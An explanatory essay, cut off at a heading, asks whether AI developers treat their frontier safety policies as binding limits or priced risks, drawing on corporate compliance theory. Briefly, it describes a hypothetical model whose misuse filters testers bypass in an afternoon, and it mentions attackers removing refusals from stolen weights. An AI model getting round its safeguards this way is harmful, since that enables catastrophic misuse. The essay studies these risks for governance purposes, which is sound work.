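# Do AI developers treat their own safety commitments as binding limits or as priced risks?

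## What AI developers promise in their safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a set of rules that an AI developer publishes for itself, covering the risk of catastrophe from its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, all have one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, counts twelve developers with such policies. The best-known promise in these policies is that if a model becomes dangerous enough, the company will hold it back until it has protections that match the danger.

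Suppose a developer's newest model can help amateurs make a biological weapon. The filters to block this need eight more weeks of work, and a rival will launch a comparable model in two weeks. Under its own policy the company must wait, and it may lose customers and investors by doing so. If the company treats its promise as a binding limit, those losses do not count as a reason to launch. If it treats the promise as a priced risk, it compares them with what it would lose by breaking the promise, and launches if waiting would lose it more.

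This problem was hypothetical until recently. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, OpenAI still rated its most advanced models as too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. By September 2026, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, which meets the highest danger level the company has defined for cyberattacks, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

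### The parts of an if-then commitment

In explaining a rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) calls these conditional promises "if-then commitments". A complete one has four parts: a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, a safeguard the developer must then have, and a requirement to delay if the safeguard is missing.

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains all four. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model is High if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a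 known weapon, compared with the tools they had in 2021. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can carry out the whole engineering process without a human.

Heron is a hypothetical model whose developer has adopted these rules. Before release, engineers test a version of Heron that rarely refuses requests, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They run automated tests with a warning score set in advance, and Heron exceeds it. The developer can then order slower work, such as a laboratory study, to check the result.

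OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold partly by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a high test score alone does not settle the matter. The evidence can also be poor. By early 2026 Anthropic's models were passing most of its quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The company reports that it put the safeguards in place anyway in doubtful cases.

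If Heron's developer decides the model is High, it needs safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for dangerous conversations, and perhaps limiting access to vetted users. It also needs security strong enough to stop a thief from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. Testers then attack these defences, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, in OpenAI's wording. OpenAI gives examples of evidence that would count towards meeting this standard, but no figure for how much risk may remain.

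The testers get past Heron's filters in an afternoon. The developer must now delay the release until it has better safeguards. If Heron had reached Critical, the developer would also have had to pause training, because OpenAI's rule at that level is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Astra was a test of that rule in August 2026.

Heron's developer still has ways to launch on time without openly breaking its promise. It can re-examine the tests and conclude that the model falls just short of the threshold. It can patch the filters and judge them good enough. It can sell only to trusted customers and count that restriction as the safeguard, which OpenAI (2023) expressly allowed in the first version of its framework. Or it can amend the policy. Any of these might be an honest response to new evidence, and an outsider will often struggle to tell whether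 it is.

### Where the policies came from

Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later edition, describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The original grouped these measures into increasingly strict sets called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left those from the fourth upwards largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would require.

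Anthropic made safeguards a condition of launch partly to push its staff to build them in time. It also wanted its policy to start a "race to the top" in which other developers copied the idea, and perhaps to shape later laws. The company credits the policy with some success both internally and externally. But a promise made partly to influence rivals is less useful if they don't respond, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause even if other developers did not.

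OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. It graded models from low to critical on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The company called a pause the last resort, though a "potentially necessary" one.

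Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, and its *Frontier safety* page lists the third and latest revision in April 2026. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, counts eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's first in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 21 May, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it.

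The strongest sentence in the Seoul text commits the signatories, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds. The wording covers building a model as well as releasing it, and makes no exception if a competitor goes ahead.

The text still leaves the companies considerable discretion. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" that may include their home governments, and they assess whether the remaining risk falls below those thresholds. They may change their approach later if they publicly explain why. The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. Six of the sixteen original signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) do not appear on METR's list of developers with published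 policies.

### Stopping training, withholding release, publishing information

A developer may have promised to stop training a model, to withhold it from customers, or to tell the public about it. These promises differ greatly in how much a developer gives up by keeping them and in how easily anyone can check them, but news coverage and the companies themselves often speak of "pausing" or "safety commitments" as if they were all the same.

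Keeping a promise to stop training would set a developer back the most, because its model stops improving while rivals carry on, and the delay can spread to every later model that would have built on it. The promise can allow some training to continue, as OpenAI's 2023 version did for work that makes a model safer. Outsiders can seldom see whether a training run has stopped, so they depend on the company's account or on a leak.

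Withholding release costs less, because the company can keep training the model and using it internally. Internal use is valuable to a developer whose models write code and run experiments, but it also carries risks that a ban on release does not address. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers some of these risks. If a model has High cyber ability, the framework requires protections against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. For High biological ability, it requires tight security during development, but requires safeguards against misuse only before the model is released to outside users.

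Developers can keep a promise to publish without delaying or withholding a model. They usually do so through a system card, the report on testing and safety that accompanies a new model. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, subject to redactions. The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers the company's models together and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. Outsiders can easily check whether such a report has appeared, but it is harder for them to judge whether it is candid, since companies may remove trade secrets and security details.

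A developer could therefore release a dangerous model and publish a frank account of it the same day, keeping its promise to publish but breaking a promise to withhold. It could also keep a model from customers for months while continuing to train it. The difference between promising to publish and promising to hold back matters most for Anthropic's 2026 policy, which consists largely of duties to report and safety goals that the company says are not "hard commitments". Its firm promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations. Publishing on schedule under that policy is evidence that Anthropic keeps its word, but little evidence of whether it would give up a launch.

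### Who writes the policy, judges the model and approves the release

In most cases the developer does all three. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". Leadership may also decide without the group, and the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the people the rules restrain also have the main say over the rules. OpenAI began a rewrite in August 2026, as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

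At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final ruling on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what the company may then build or release. The officer also settles questions about how to interpret the policy. The two propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust must also approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. This requirement is a real check, though it operates within the company's own structure. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google DeepMind's framework has a thin governance section and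 still relies on internal judgment.

The role of outsiders has grown. Anthropic must obtain a public outside review if a Risk Report covers its most capable class of model and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. It also commissions a roughly yearly check on whether it followed its own procedures. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such assessors can embarrass a developer and may catch errors its staff missed, but neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's 2025 framework gives them the power to block a release.

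Most research on why companies obey rules starts from cases in which a legislature or agency writes the rule, inspectors look for violations, and a regulator or court imposes a penalty. One standard model of a company's decision whether to comply compares the profit from a violation with the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. Under a frontier safety policy, the developer itself writes the rule, gathers most of the evidence and decides whether it has complied. The policy itself imposes no fine, although laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to have frameworks of this kind. Pressure to comply comes mainly from employees, customers, journalists and lawmakers, who can respond only to problems they notice.

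The older theories remain useful, but anyone who applies them here has to look beyond open violations. A developer under commercial pressure may never need to break its rule if it can interpret an ambiguous test in its own favor, or rewrite the rule a month before it would constrain it.

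## Three explanations of why firms obey or break rules

When a company breaks a safety rule, an inspector has to work out why before deciding how to respond. In their 1984 essay *The Criminology of the Corporation and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies*, the American political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz argued that officials and scholars were relying on three different views of the firm, each with a different cause of law-breaking and a different remedy.

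The calculating firm, which Kagan and Scholz called the "amoral calculator", seeks profit and estimates risks well. It breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it will lose in penalties. An inspector should treat such a firm as a police officer would, checking often and punishing hard enough to make violations unprofitable.

The citizen firm ("political citizen" in the essay) normally obeys the law, partly on principle and partly because it believes that doing so serves its long-term interest. Its managers resist rules they consider arbitrary or unreasonable. Punishment tends to make them resist more, so the inspector does better to persuade them that the rule makes sense, and to adjust it if their objections are valid.

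An incompetent firm intends to comply but fails, for example because head office doesn't supervise its plants or nobody tells the night shift about a new limit. Such a firm needs advice, which a fine doesn't provide, so the inspector acts as a consultant.

A leaking valve could fit any of these explanations. The plant manager may have skipped the maintenance to save money, thought the maintenance schedule pointless, or never received it. If an inspector guesses wrong, friendly advice lets a calculating firm keep breaking the rules, while a heavy fine can turn a cooperative firm hostile. Kagan and Scholz thought each explanation was true of some firms some of the time, and wanted inspectors to be ready to change roles.

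### The arithmetic of the calculating firm

The theory behind the calculating firm comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In Becker's model, people offend when they expect to do better by offending than by using their time and money in some other way. For a company, this means that it violates a rule when

*g* > *p* × *F*

where *g* is what it gains from the violation, *p* is the chance that someone catches and punishes it, and *F* is the size of the penalty. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

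Suppose a paper mill can save $400,000 a year by switching off a filter. Inspectors catch one violation in ten, and the fine is $2 million. The expected penalty is $200,000, so the mill switches off the filter and comes out $200,000 ahead on average. The government can make the filter worth running by raising the expected penalty to $500,000, either by catching one violation in four or by raising the fine to $5 million. In Becker's model, the larger fine is the better option, because raising a fine costs little and catching more violators takes more inspectors. But fines can only rise so far, since a firm cannot pay more than it owns and courts are reluctant to ruin a company over a minor breach.

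*F* can include losses other than fines, such as a clean-up bill, lost customers or a fall in the share price. A defender of the theory could even add the manager's guilty conscience, but Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) object to this in *Responsive Regulation*. They give the example of an Australian taxpayer, "Smith", who could deduct air fares that somebody else has already paid for, with little risk of detection, and doesn't. A cynic could say that Smith is honest because his mother praised him for it as a child and he still enjoys the feeling. But if every honest act counts as self-interest, no behaviour could show the theory to be wrong. Testing it requires limiting *F* to losses that a firm could plausibly estimate, such as fines and lost business.

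### The British dispute over cooperative enforcement

Around 1990 most regulators preferred persuasion to prosecution, and scholars whom critics called the "compliance school" defended this approach. Pearce and Tombs attacked that defence in *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism* (1990). They described it as assuming that corporate offences are unlike other crimes, so the law should treat them differently. It also assumed, in their account, that companies are citizens who sometimes err, more often through incompetence than intent, and so need advice more than punishment.

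Pearce and Tombs argued that neither logic nor evidence supported these premises. They thought the need to make a profit to survive forces a company to weigh obedience against its cost, however decent its managers are. They wanted tougher enforcement and a better legal basis for holding corporations criminally responsible.

Keith Hawkins, who had studied British pollution inspectors, replied in the same issue with *Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy, and Aunt Sally* (1990). An Aunt Sally is a fairground dummy that people throw things at, and Hawkins used the term to suggest that his critics had set up an easy target. He argued that companies commit a vast number of violations, many of which most people would regard as minor, and that agencies have little money. Inspectors therefore have to choose whom to prosecute, and will sometimes advise instead. He added that no single strategy makes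 every firm comply. Pearce and Tombs answered in 1991, and Hawkins ended the exchange with a four-page reply subtitled "More of the Same from Pearce and Tombs".

Only part of this dispute is about motives. Hawkins's argument from scarce resources would hold even if every firm were a calculator, since an agency that cannot prosecute everyone must still choose whom to prosecute. But his claim that no one strategy works on all firms conflicts with Pearce and Tombs's view. If all firms were purely calculators, a large enough expected penalty should work on nearly all of them.

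Twenty years later, Tombs and David Whyte argued in *A deadly consensus* (2010) that the cooperative approach rests on the assumption that most firms obey voluntarily and only a few need watching, which governments find convenient when they want to cut inspection. Britain's workplace safety agency, the Health and Safety Executive, brought half as many prosecutions in 2007/08 as in 1999/2000. It also issued 42 per cent fewer formal notices, a milder measure, in 2007/08 than five years earlier. Braithwaite had advised regulators to walk softly and carry a big stick, but Tombs and Whyte replied that agencies which adopt this advice tend to give up the threat of tough enforcement.

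Tombs and Whyte's figures are good evidence that cooperative enforcement can weaken under political pressure, but they provide little evidence of why firms comply. Tombs and Whyte themselves consider the injury statistics too flawed to show whether workplaces became more dangerous as enforcement fell.

Later research partly supports both sides on how common offending is. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026) describes a review of 33 studies that followed companies over time. Most of the studies found that offending was common, as Pearce and Tombs would expect, but a small number of firms accounted for a disproportionate share of the violations that authorities detected. This concentration may partly reflect where inspectors look, because inspectors who keep returning to known offenders will keep finding violations there.

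### Responsive regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite tried to get past the argument by dropping the assumption that a firm has one motive. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspections in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. He often heard managers talk about responsibility and then saw them do nothing about it. But he also quite often saw for-profit nursing homes agree to expensive improvements where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. When asked why, managers said it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed.

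The homes combined money and care in different ways. Some treated a standard of care as fixed and pursued profit only after meeting it, which Ayres and Braithwaite call a "lexical" ordering, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. Certain homes in Australia and the United States refused to tie residents down under any circumstances, although restraints reduce the number of staff a home needs. In Nevada in 1986, by contrast, homes were physically restraining 77 per cent of residents. A fixed standard could also be very low. Two grim homes provided little beyond food and basic nursing, yet each kept caring for a resident who had run out of money, at a substantial loss, because the owner would not put a patient on the street.

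Other firms behaved responsibly until the sum at stake passed some threshold, then acted as if only profit mattered. Below that threshold, an observer cannot tell such a firm from one whose commitment is unconditional.

Senior executives at one very profitable American chain told staff and middle managers to give residents whatever they needed and not to think about cost. They believed that excellent care attracted wealthy residents, and that staff who started counting costs would spoil that care. So the nurses were working under something like a binding limit, which the executives had adopted because it was profitable.

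Even individuals were inconsistent. Braithwaite spent three days with an administrator who cared deeply about her residents, enjoyed power over them, and watched the budget. He found that people on both sides of an inspection tended to put their best self forward, and they may have done the same in front of a researcher. Ayres and Braithwaite do not estimate how common each mixture of motives is, so the fieldwork shows that costly obedience happens without a legal threat, but not how often.

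They advise regulators to use tit-for-tat, a strategy Scholz had worked out for the calculating firm using game theory. The regulator begins by cooperating, punishes the firm when it cheats, and forgives it when it reforms. A calculating firm learns that cooperating is more profitable over repeated dealings. A responsible firm is not insulted by being treated as a criminal, and it sees that cheats are punished. Punishing everyone from the start would waste money, make well-meaning firms resentful, and encourage lawyers to look for loopholes that officials then have to close with more rules.

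For the strategy to work, the regulator needs a range of penalties that it can escalate when persuasion fails. Ayres and Braithwaite picture a pyramid with persuasion, the most used method, at the base, fines higher up, and measures that stop the firm from operating, such as taking away its licence, at the top. They expect agencies with the most severe measures at the top to need them least. In support they cite Chester Bowles, who helped to run American price controls during the Second World War. Nobody had measured the shares, but Bowles reckoned that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey as long as the threat to punish the cheats was credible.

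Ayres and Braithwaite admit that persuasion fails if a profit-seeking firm and a regulator meet only once, because the firm has no future dealings to protect and will cheat. This exception matters for AI developers.

### Why firms comply when penalties are small

In 1988 the American economist Winston Harrington wrote that pollution control agencies rarely inspected factories and seldom fined the violators they caught, yet most factories appeared to comply most of the time. Becker's formula did not seem to explain this pattern, which other economists named the Harrington paradox.

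In the pulp and paper industry, for example, Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, cite figures showing that the US Environmental Protection Agency brought only 64 legal actions between January 1975 and July 1985. The average fine was $89,437, while pollution equipment for a single mill can cost many millions. Yet an agency study of 56 mills in the south-eastern states in the early 1980s classed only 6 per cent as seriously out of compliance with their permits.

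In Harrington's own explanation, the firm still weighs costs and benefits. An agency can put violators on a watch list and inspect them far more often, so a factory obeys today to avoid years of scrutiny, which may cost it much more than the fine.

Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle questioned in 2006 whether there was a paradox to explain. In Norwegian enforcement data, they found many minor violations, for which firms could expect little punishment, and few serious ones, for which the authorities could credibly threaten harsh penalties. Becker would have predicted roughly this pattern. The compliance figures may also be too high. Heyes (1994) pointed out that inspectors can miss a violation, or find one but gather too little evidence for a penalty. Much of the pollution data also comes from polluters, who have to monitor and report their own discharges.

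The paradox therefore supports the citizen-firm explanation less than it first appears to. Firms that do much more than the law requires are harder to explain by the expected penalty, because a discharge within the legal limit carries no penalty.

### Fourteen pulp mills and the "social license"

Kagan and colleagues found firms of this kind among fourteen pulp mills in British Columbia, Australia, New Zealand, Washington state and Georgia. They interviewed managers at every mill and, for most mills, regulators, head-office staff or environmental activists who knew it. They graded each mill's management on a scale from "laggard" to "true believer" before analysing the pollution data, so that the data would not influence the grades. They compared the mills' wastewater in 1998 and 1999. One of their main measures was biological oxygen demand, the standard gauge of organic pollution in water.

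None of the mills was systematically evading its permit. At the nine American and Canadian mills where the researchers could make the comparison, organic pollution averaged 38 per cent of the legal limit. American mills were no cleaner on average than mills in the other countries, even though regulators in the United States had a reputation for detailed rules and heavy penalties and those elsewhere preferred to negotiate. Mills within the same state or province differed as much as mills in different countries.

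Management style was a better predictor of pollution. True believers discharged an average of 1,288 kilograms of organic pollution a day. "Committed compliers", which took obeying the law seriously but aimed at little beyond it, averaged 3,607, and the one "reluctant complier" discharged an estimated 4,726. The correlation between management style and organic pollution was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match.

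The sample is too small to separate the effect of management from the effects of money or location. Mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s also tended to be cleaner at the end of the decade. The mills had agreed to take part, and three of them were chosen for their good reputation, so the worst polluters in the industry may well be missing.

Managers told the researchers that they needed a "social license" as well as a legal permit. *Social license and environmental protection*, another article from the project, defines this as the pressure on a company to meet society's expectations, whether or not they are written into law. Two mills in Washington state illustrate this pressure. One is on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and close to several active environmental groups. Its environmental manager met with such groups two or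 three times a month, and when a pipe burst he called the regulator and then the activists. The other mill is the main employer in a small town miles from the nearest large city. Its parent company is the larger of the two, but the mill discharged almost four times as much organic pollution as the city mill.

A calculating firm could behave the same way, since angry neighbours can block an expansion or lobby for stricter rules. Calculation explains less well why mills under similar pressure reacted differently. The city mill became open to local activists only after it changed owners, and a New Zealand mill that Greenpeace had targeted took the protesters to court and decided to endure the pressure.

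The study also contains evidence of incompetence. At the seven American mills with records of chemical spills, true believers had none in two years, while committed compliers averaged 3.5 a year. A manager at one mill said a single year's environmental mistakes cost $2.8 million in lost production and extra expenses, not fines, which no firm would choose as a way to make money.

The largest reductions in pollution, however, came from expensive equipment, which the mills generally bought because a regulation required it or was about to. Kagan and colleagues think regulation overcame the financial objections partly because it implied that every competitor would have to spend the same. One Canadian mill went further than its rivals, investing $1 billion in new facilities and trying to bleach its pulp without any chlorine, but the product cost more and sold poorly, and the mill backed off. In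 this industry, good management and outside pressure made firms more careful in their daily work than the law demanded, but were seldom enough to make them accept sacrifices that could put them at a serious disadvantage unless a rule bound everyone.

### What each kind of firm would do with its own rule

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state steps in if the company fails to enforce them. A frontier safety policy by itself provides only the first of these steps. It also lacks much of what gave the pulp mills a social license. Neighbours can see and smell what a mill is doing, and the mill must report its discharges by law, but outsiders have few ways to observe a training run or a model in use inside the company.

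A calculating firm in this position can still be penalized by customers, employees, investors and lawmakers if they find out. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that failed its safeguard tests, would gain $300 million by launching at once instead of waiting. It puts the chance of exposure at one in five and the resulting loss of contracts and staff at $500 million. The expected loss is $100 million, so it launches. The same firm would publish its system card on time, because the card costs little to write and everyone would notice if it were missing. We should therefore expect a calculating developer to break promises that are expensive to keep when outsiders are unlikely to notice.

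A calculating firm would rarely need to break a promise outright, since it can reinterpret or amend its own rule, or set a threshold that its models will not reach for years. If it drafts its rules well, it could have a perfect record of compliance.

A citizen firm breaks rules that it finds unreasonable, but it is unlikely to find a rule it has just written unreasonable. It should therefore keep an expensive promise even when nobody would notice a breach. It may still change its mind if circumstances change, for instance if rivals press ahead without similar precautions and it concludes that its own restraint no longer makes anyone safer. It would then argue its case in public and change the policy openly. A calculating firm would have good reason to offer the same arguments, so the stated reasons for an amendment are poor evidence of which type a firm is.

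An incompetent firm misses its own deadlines, runs the wrong version of a test, or forgets to tell the engineers what the policy requires. Its failures don't depend on how much compliance costs, so it will break even promises that would have cost almost nothing to keep. It should correct a mistake once somebody points it out, but without an inspector the mistake can last until an employee or an outside researcher happens to notice. Incompetence can also be partly a choice, if a company decides that a properly staffed compliance team is not worth the expense.

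The hardest firm to judge is one that behaves responsibly until doing so would cost more than a certain amount. For years it would publish its reports, delay minor releases and fund its safety team, all in good faith. But a promise to stop work on a model at the highest danger level may be tested only once, with more at stake than in all the earlier promises combined. That test would be close to the single encounter in which Ayres and Braithwaite expected persuasion to fail.

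## The difference between a limit and a price

A developer that treats its safety promise as a priced risk estimates the gain from releasing an unready model now, *G*, and the expected loss, *L*, and releases the model when *G* > *L*. This is Becker's formula applied to a promise instead of a law. A developer that treats the promise as a binding limit rules out immediate release before comparing *G* and *L*, so its decision stays the same however large *G* becomes.

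Suppose two AI labs have promised not to release a model that fails its safeguard tests, and each has a model that failed. Each puts the expected loss from an unsafe release at $400 million and needs four weeks to fix its safeguards. The first lab treats its promise as a priced risk, so it will release early if waiting would cost more than that expected loss. The second treats its promise as a binding limit and will wait whatever the cost. If waiting costs $50 million a week in lost revenue, the delay costs $200 million and both labs wait. If waiting costs $150 million a week, the delay costs $600 million. The first lab then releases its model, expecting to come out $200 million ahead, while the second waits and loses the $600 million.

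The labs act differently only when a week's delay costs more than $100 million, but that threshold depends on the length of the delay. The pricing lab would release even at $50 million a week if the repair took nine weeks.

The answer also depends on who would bear the $400 million loss. If the figure includes harm to strangers, the pricing lab is doing an honest cost-benefit analysis, and its managers may be public-spirited. But if $300 million of the loss would fall on strangers and the lab counts only its own $100 million, it releases even at $50 million a week. Kagan and Scholz's calculating firm both prices its promises and ignores other people's losses, but a firm can do one without the other.

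### What a price does and what a rule does

The legal economist Robert Cooter drew this distinction for law in general in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). He defined a price as what people pay for doing what the law permits, and a sanction as what they suffer for doing what it forbids. A parking meter charges a price, and a parking ticket is a sanction. Both cost money, but they affect behaviour differently.

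Suppose a government charges paper mills $100 for every tonne of waste they discharge. Each mill compares the charge with the cost of cleaning up one more tonne, so if the charge rises to $110, many mills will clean up a little more. Suppose instead that the government forbids any mill to discharge more than 50 tonnes, with a fine of $1 million. The fine makes the fifty-first tonne far more expensive than the fiftieth, so most mills stay within the limit. Raising the fine to $1.1 million would change few of their decisions, but lowering the limit to 40 tonnes would change many. Cooter (1998), in *Models of Morality in Law and Economics*, restated the general point that people respond strongly to where the law sets the limit, and much less to moderate changes in the penalty or in how often officials impose it.

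A mill that cares only about money will also stay within the limit, because the fine far exceeds the cost of cleaning up one more tonne. So Cooter's distinction concerns the costs a rule creates, and a firm that weighs only those costs will act like a law-abiding one if the sanction is large enough.

*The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) uses promises to explain the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of how people reason. An ordinary reason counts for or against doing something, while an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Someone who makes a promise gains an ordinary reason to keep it and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons against keeping it.

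If I have promised to meet you for lunch, I shouldn't stay at home because I am a bit tired or because my neighbour is having a nice brunch. Those are still good reasons, and the brunch may even be the better way to spend the day. I may not break the promise for them, even though it doesn't cancel or outweigh them. But if an elderly relative urgently needs help, I may be right to miss lunch, because the promise never excluded that sort of reason. Even a fairly trivial promise can therefore bind without being absolute.

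Heuer also discusses a parent who has promised to choose a school purely in the child's interest. The best school is expensive and far away. The parent keeps the promise by choosing it, but the fees and the long commute are still burdens, and the parent can reasonably regret them.

The bound lab is in the same position. Its $600 million loss is real, and its finance director can reasonably be unhappy about it. The lab is also free to enjoy any good publicity from waiting, since Heuer's version of the account excludes only reasons for breaking the promise. But a company has no single mind that can set a reason aside, so it has to build the exclusion into its procedures. For instance, it could let the staff who judge the safeguards see the test results but not the sales forecast.

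Raz's account is contested. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (2024) points out that someone faced with conflicting mandatory rules can also settle the conflict by weighing the values on each side. A person who gives a promise enormous weight will nearly always act like someone who excludes the reasons against keeping it. They will act differently only when those reasons carry enormous weight too, and some AI developers may now face stakes of that size.

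### Whether companies may treat the law as a price

The best-known argument for treating law as a price comes from an article about takeovers, *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1982). When one company bids for another, the target's managers sometimes sue to stop the bid, claiming that the merger would violate antitrust law. Easterbrook and Fischel thought that these managers were protecting their own positions, and that managers should not pursue their own idea of the public interest at their investors' expense. In footnotes, they extended this argument to obeying the law. In their view, the penalty for breaking an economic regulation measures how much lawmakers want companies to sacrifice to comply, so managers, who work for the investors, should break the rule when doing so is worth more than the penalty. They excluded acts that are wrong in themselves,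 such as violence.

Williams (1998), in *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency*, rejected the "law as price" view and argued that companies are obliged to obey the law and may not choose to pay the penalty instead. Each premise of Easterbrook and Fischel's argument for that view is open to challenge.

Easterbrook and Fischel assume that the penalty shows how much sacrifice lawmakers want. *Profiting from Pollution*, a study of civil violations of the US Clean Air Act, found that 36 per cent were profitable even after the fine, including almost every large one. Fines would have to be four times higher to meet the Environmental Protection Agency's stated goal of removing the economic benefit of breaking the rules. That goal also fits poorly with the theory, because an official who saw a fine as a price would set it equal to the harm and let companies with more to gain go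 ahead. An agency that tries to take away the whole gain presumably wants nobody to go ahead. Perhaps the government should raise its fines, as the theory's defenders can reply, but until it does, a manager cannot tell from the fine how much compliance is worth to the public.

The theory also assumes that a company which pays the penalty has done all that the law requires. But lawmakers who want to sell permission can levy a tax or issue permits, and in these cases they chose to forbid. Cooter adds that a wrong becomes more serious as it passes from accidental to reckless to intentional. Prices don't depend on intent in this way, and a baker charges the same for a loaf whether the customer picked it up deliberately or by mistake. The theory is most plausible for minor technical rules, since most people don't see a delivery firm that double-parks and pays its tickets as a criminal enterprise.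 But releasing a model that could help someone kill thousands of people arguably falls under Easterbrook and Fischel's own exception for acts that are wrong in themselves.

Their remaining premise is that managers' duty to investors requires profitable violations. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) says this is mostly false under American corporate law. Delaware corporate law, which governs roughly half of publicly traded American companies, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to obey the law, and no contract can waive that duty. One judicial opinion held that directors "may not choose to manage an entity in an illegal fashion", even for profit. Nevada and the Cayman Islands, however, have largely removed directors' duty to watch for lawbreaking and made it harder for shareholders to sue over deliberate violations. A company can incorporate in either place without moving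 its operations there.

### Promises that nobody imposed

Easterbrook and Fischel's argument doesn't justify breaking a frontier safety policy, even if it is right about law, because it depends on a legislature having set the penalty to reflect the public interest. Nobody set the losses a developer suffers when it breaks a voluntary promise. Those losses depend on how many customers care, whether a journalist finds out, and what else is in the news that week, none of which measures the danger to the public. A lab that treats these losses as a price may still act as if accepting them gave it permission to break the promise, but nobody granted that permission.

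Williams's side of the argument also applies poorly to developers' own commitments, because a company that ignores its own policy does not defy a legislature. Where a statute requires developers to have such policies, the older debate applies again, but only to what the statute requires.

Contract law is a closer comparison, since the parties to a contract choose their own obligations. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law from the Internal Point of View* describes two ways to understand a contractual promise. The first is a duty to perform unless the other party releases you. The second, which goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, is a duty either to perform or to pay the other party what performance was worth to them. The second resembles a price, but someone has to receive the payment. A developer that breaks its safety policy and loses some customers hasn't compensated any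 of the people it put at risk. The first doesn't fit well either, because the public can't release a developer from its promise, and the developer can usually release itself by amending the policy.

Raz's account applies to a promise that a company makes freely, even if no legislature, court or payment is involved, provided the company has in fact given up certain reasons for breaking it. A policy's text may not make clear whether the company has done so. If a developer never says which reasons it has given up, it can later claim that it never gave up any.

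Managers could object that keeping an expensive voluntary promise would cheat their investors. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, argued that American law gives managers some discretion to sacrifice profits, partly because courts cannot tell which donations increase a company's profits and which reduce them. The law limits how much managers can sacrifice, and the limits tighten when managers no longer have to worry about how the market will treat them later. So the bound lab could wait four weeks without violating its investors' rights, although a very long or ruinous delay would be harder to defend.

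### The day-care experiment

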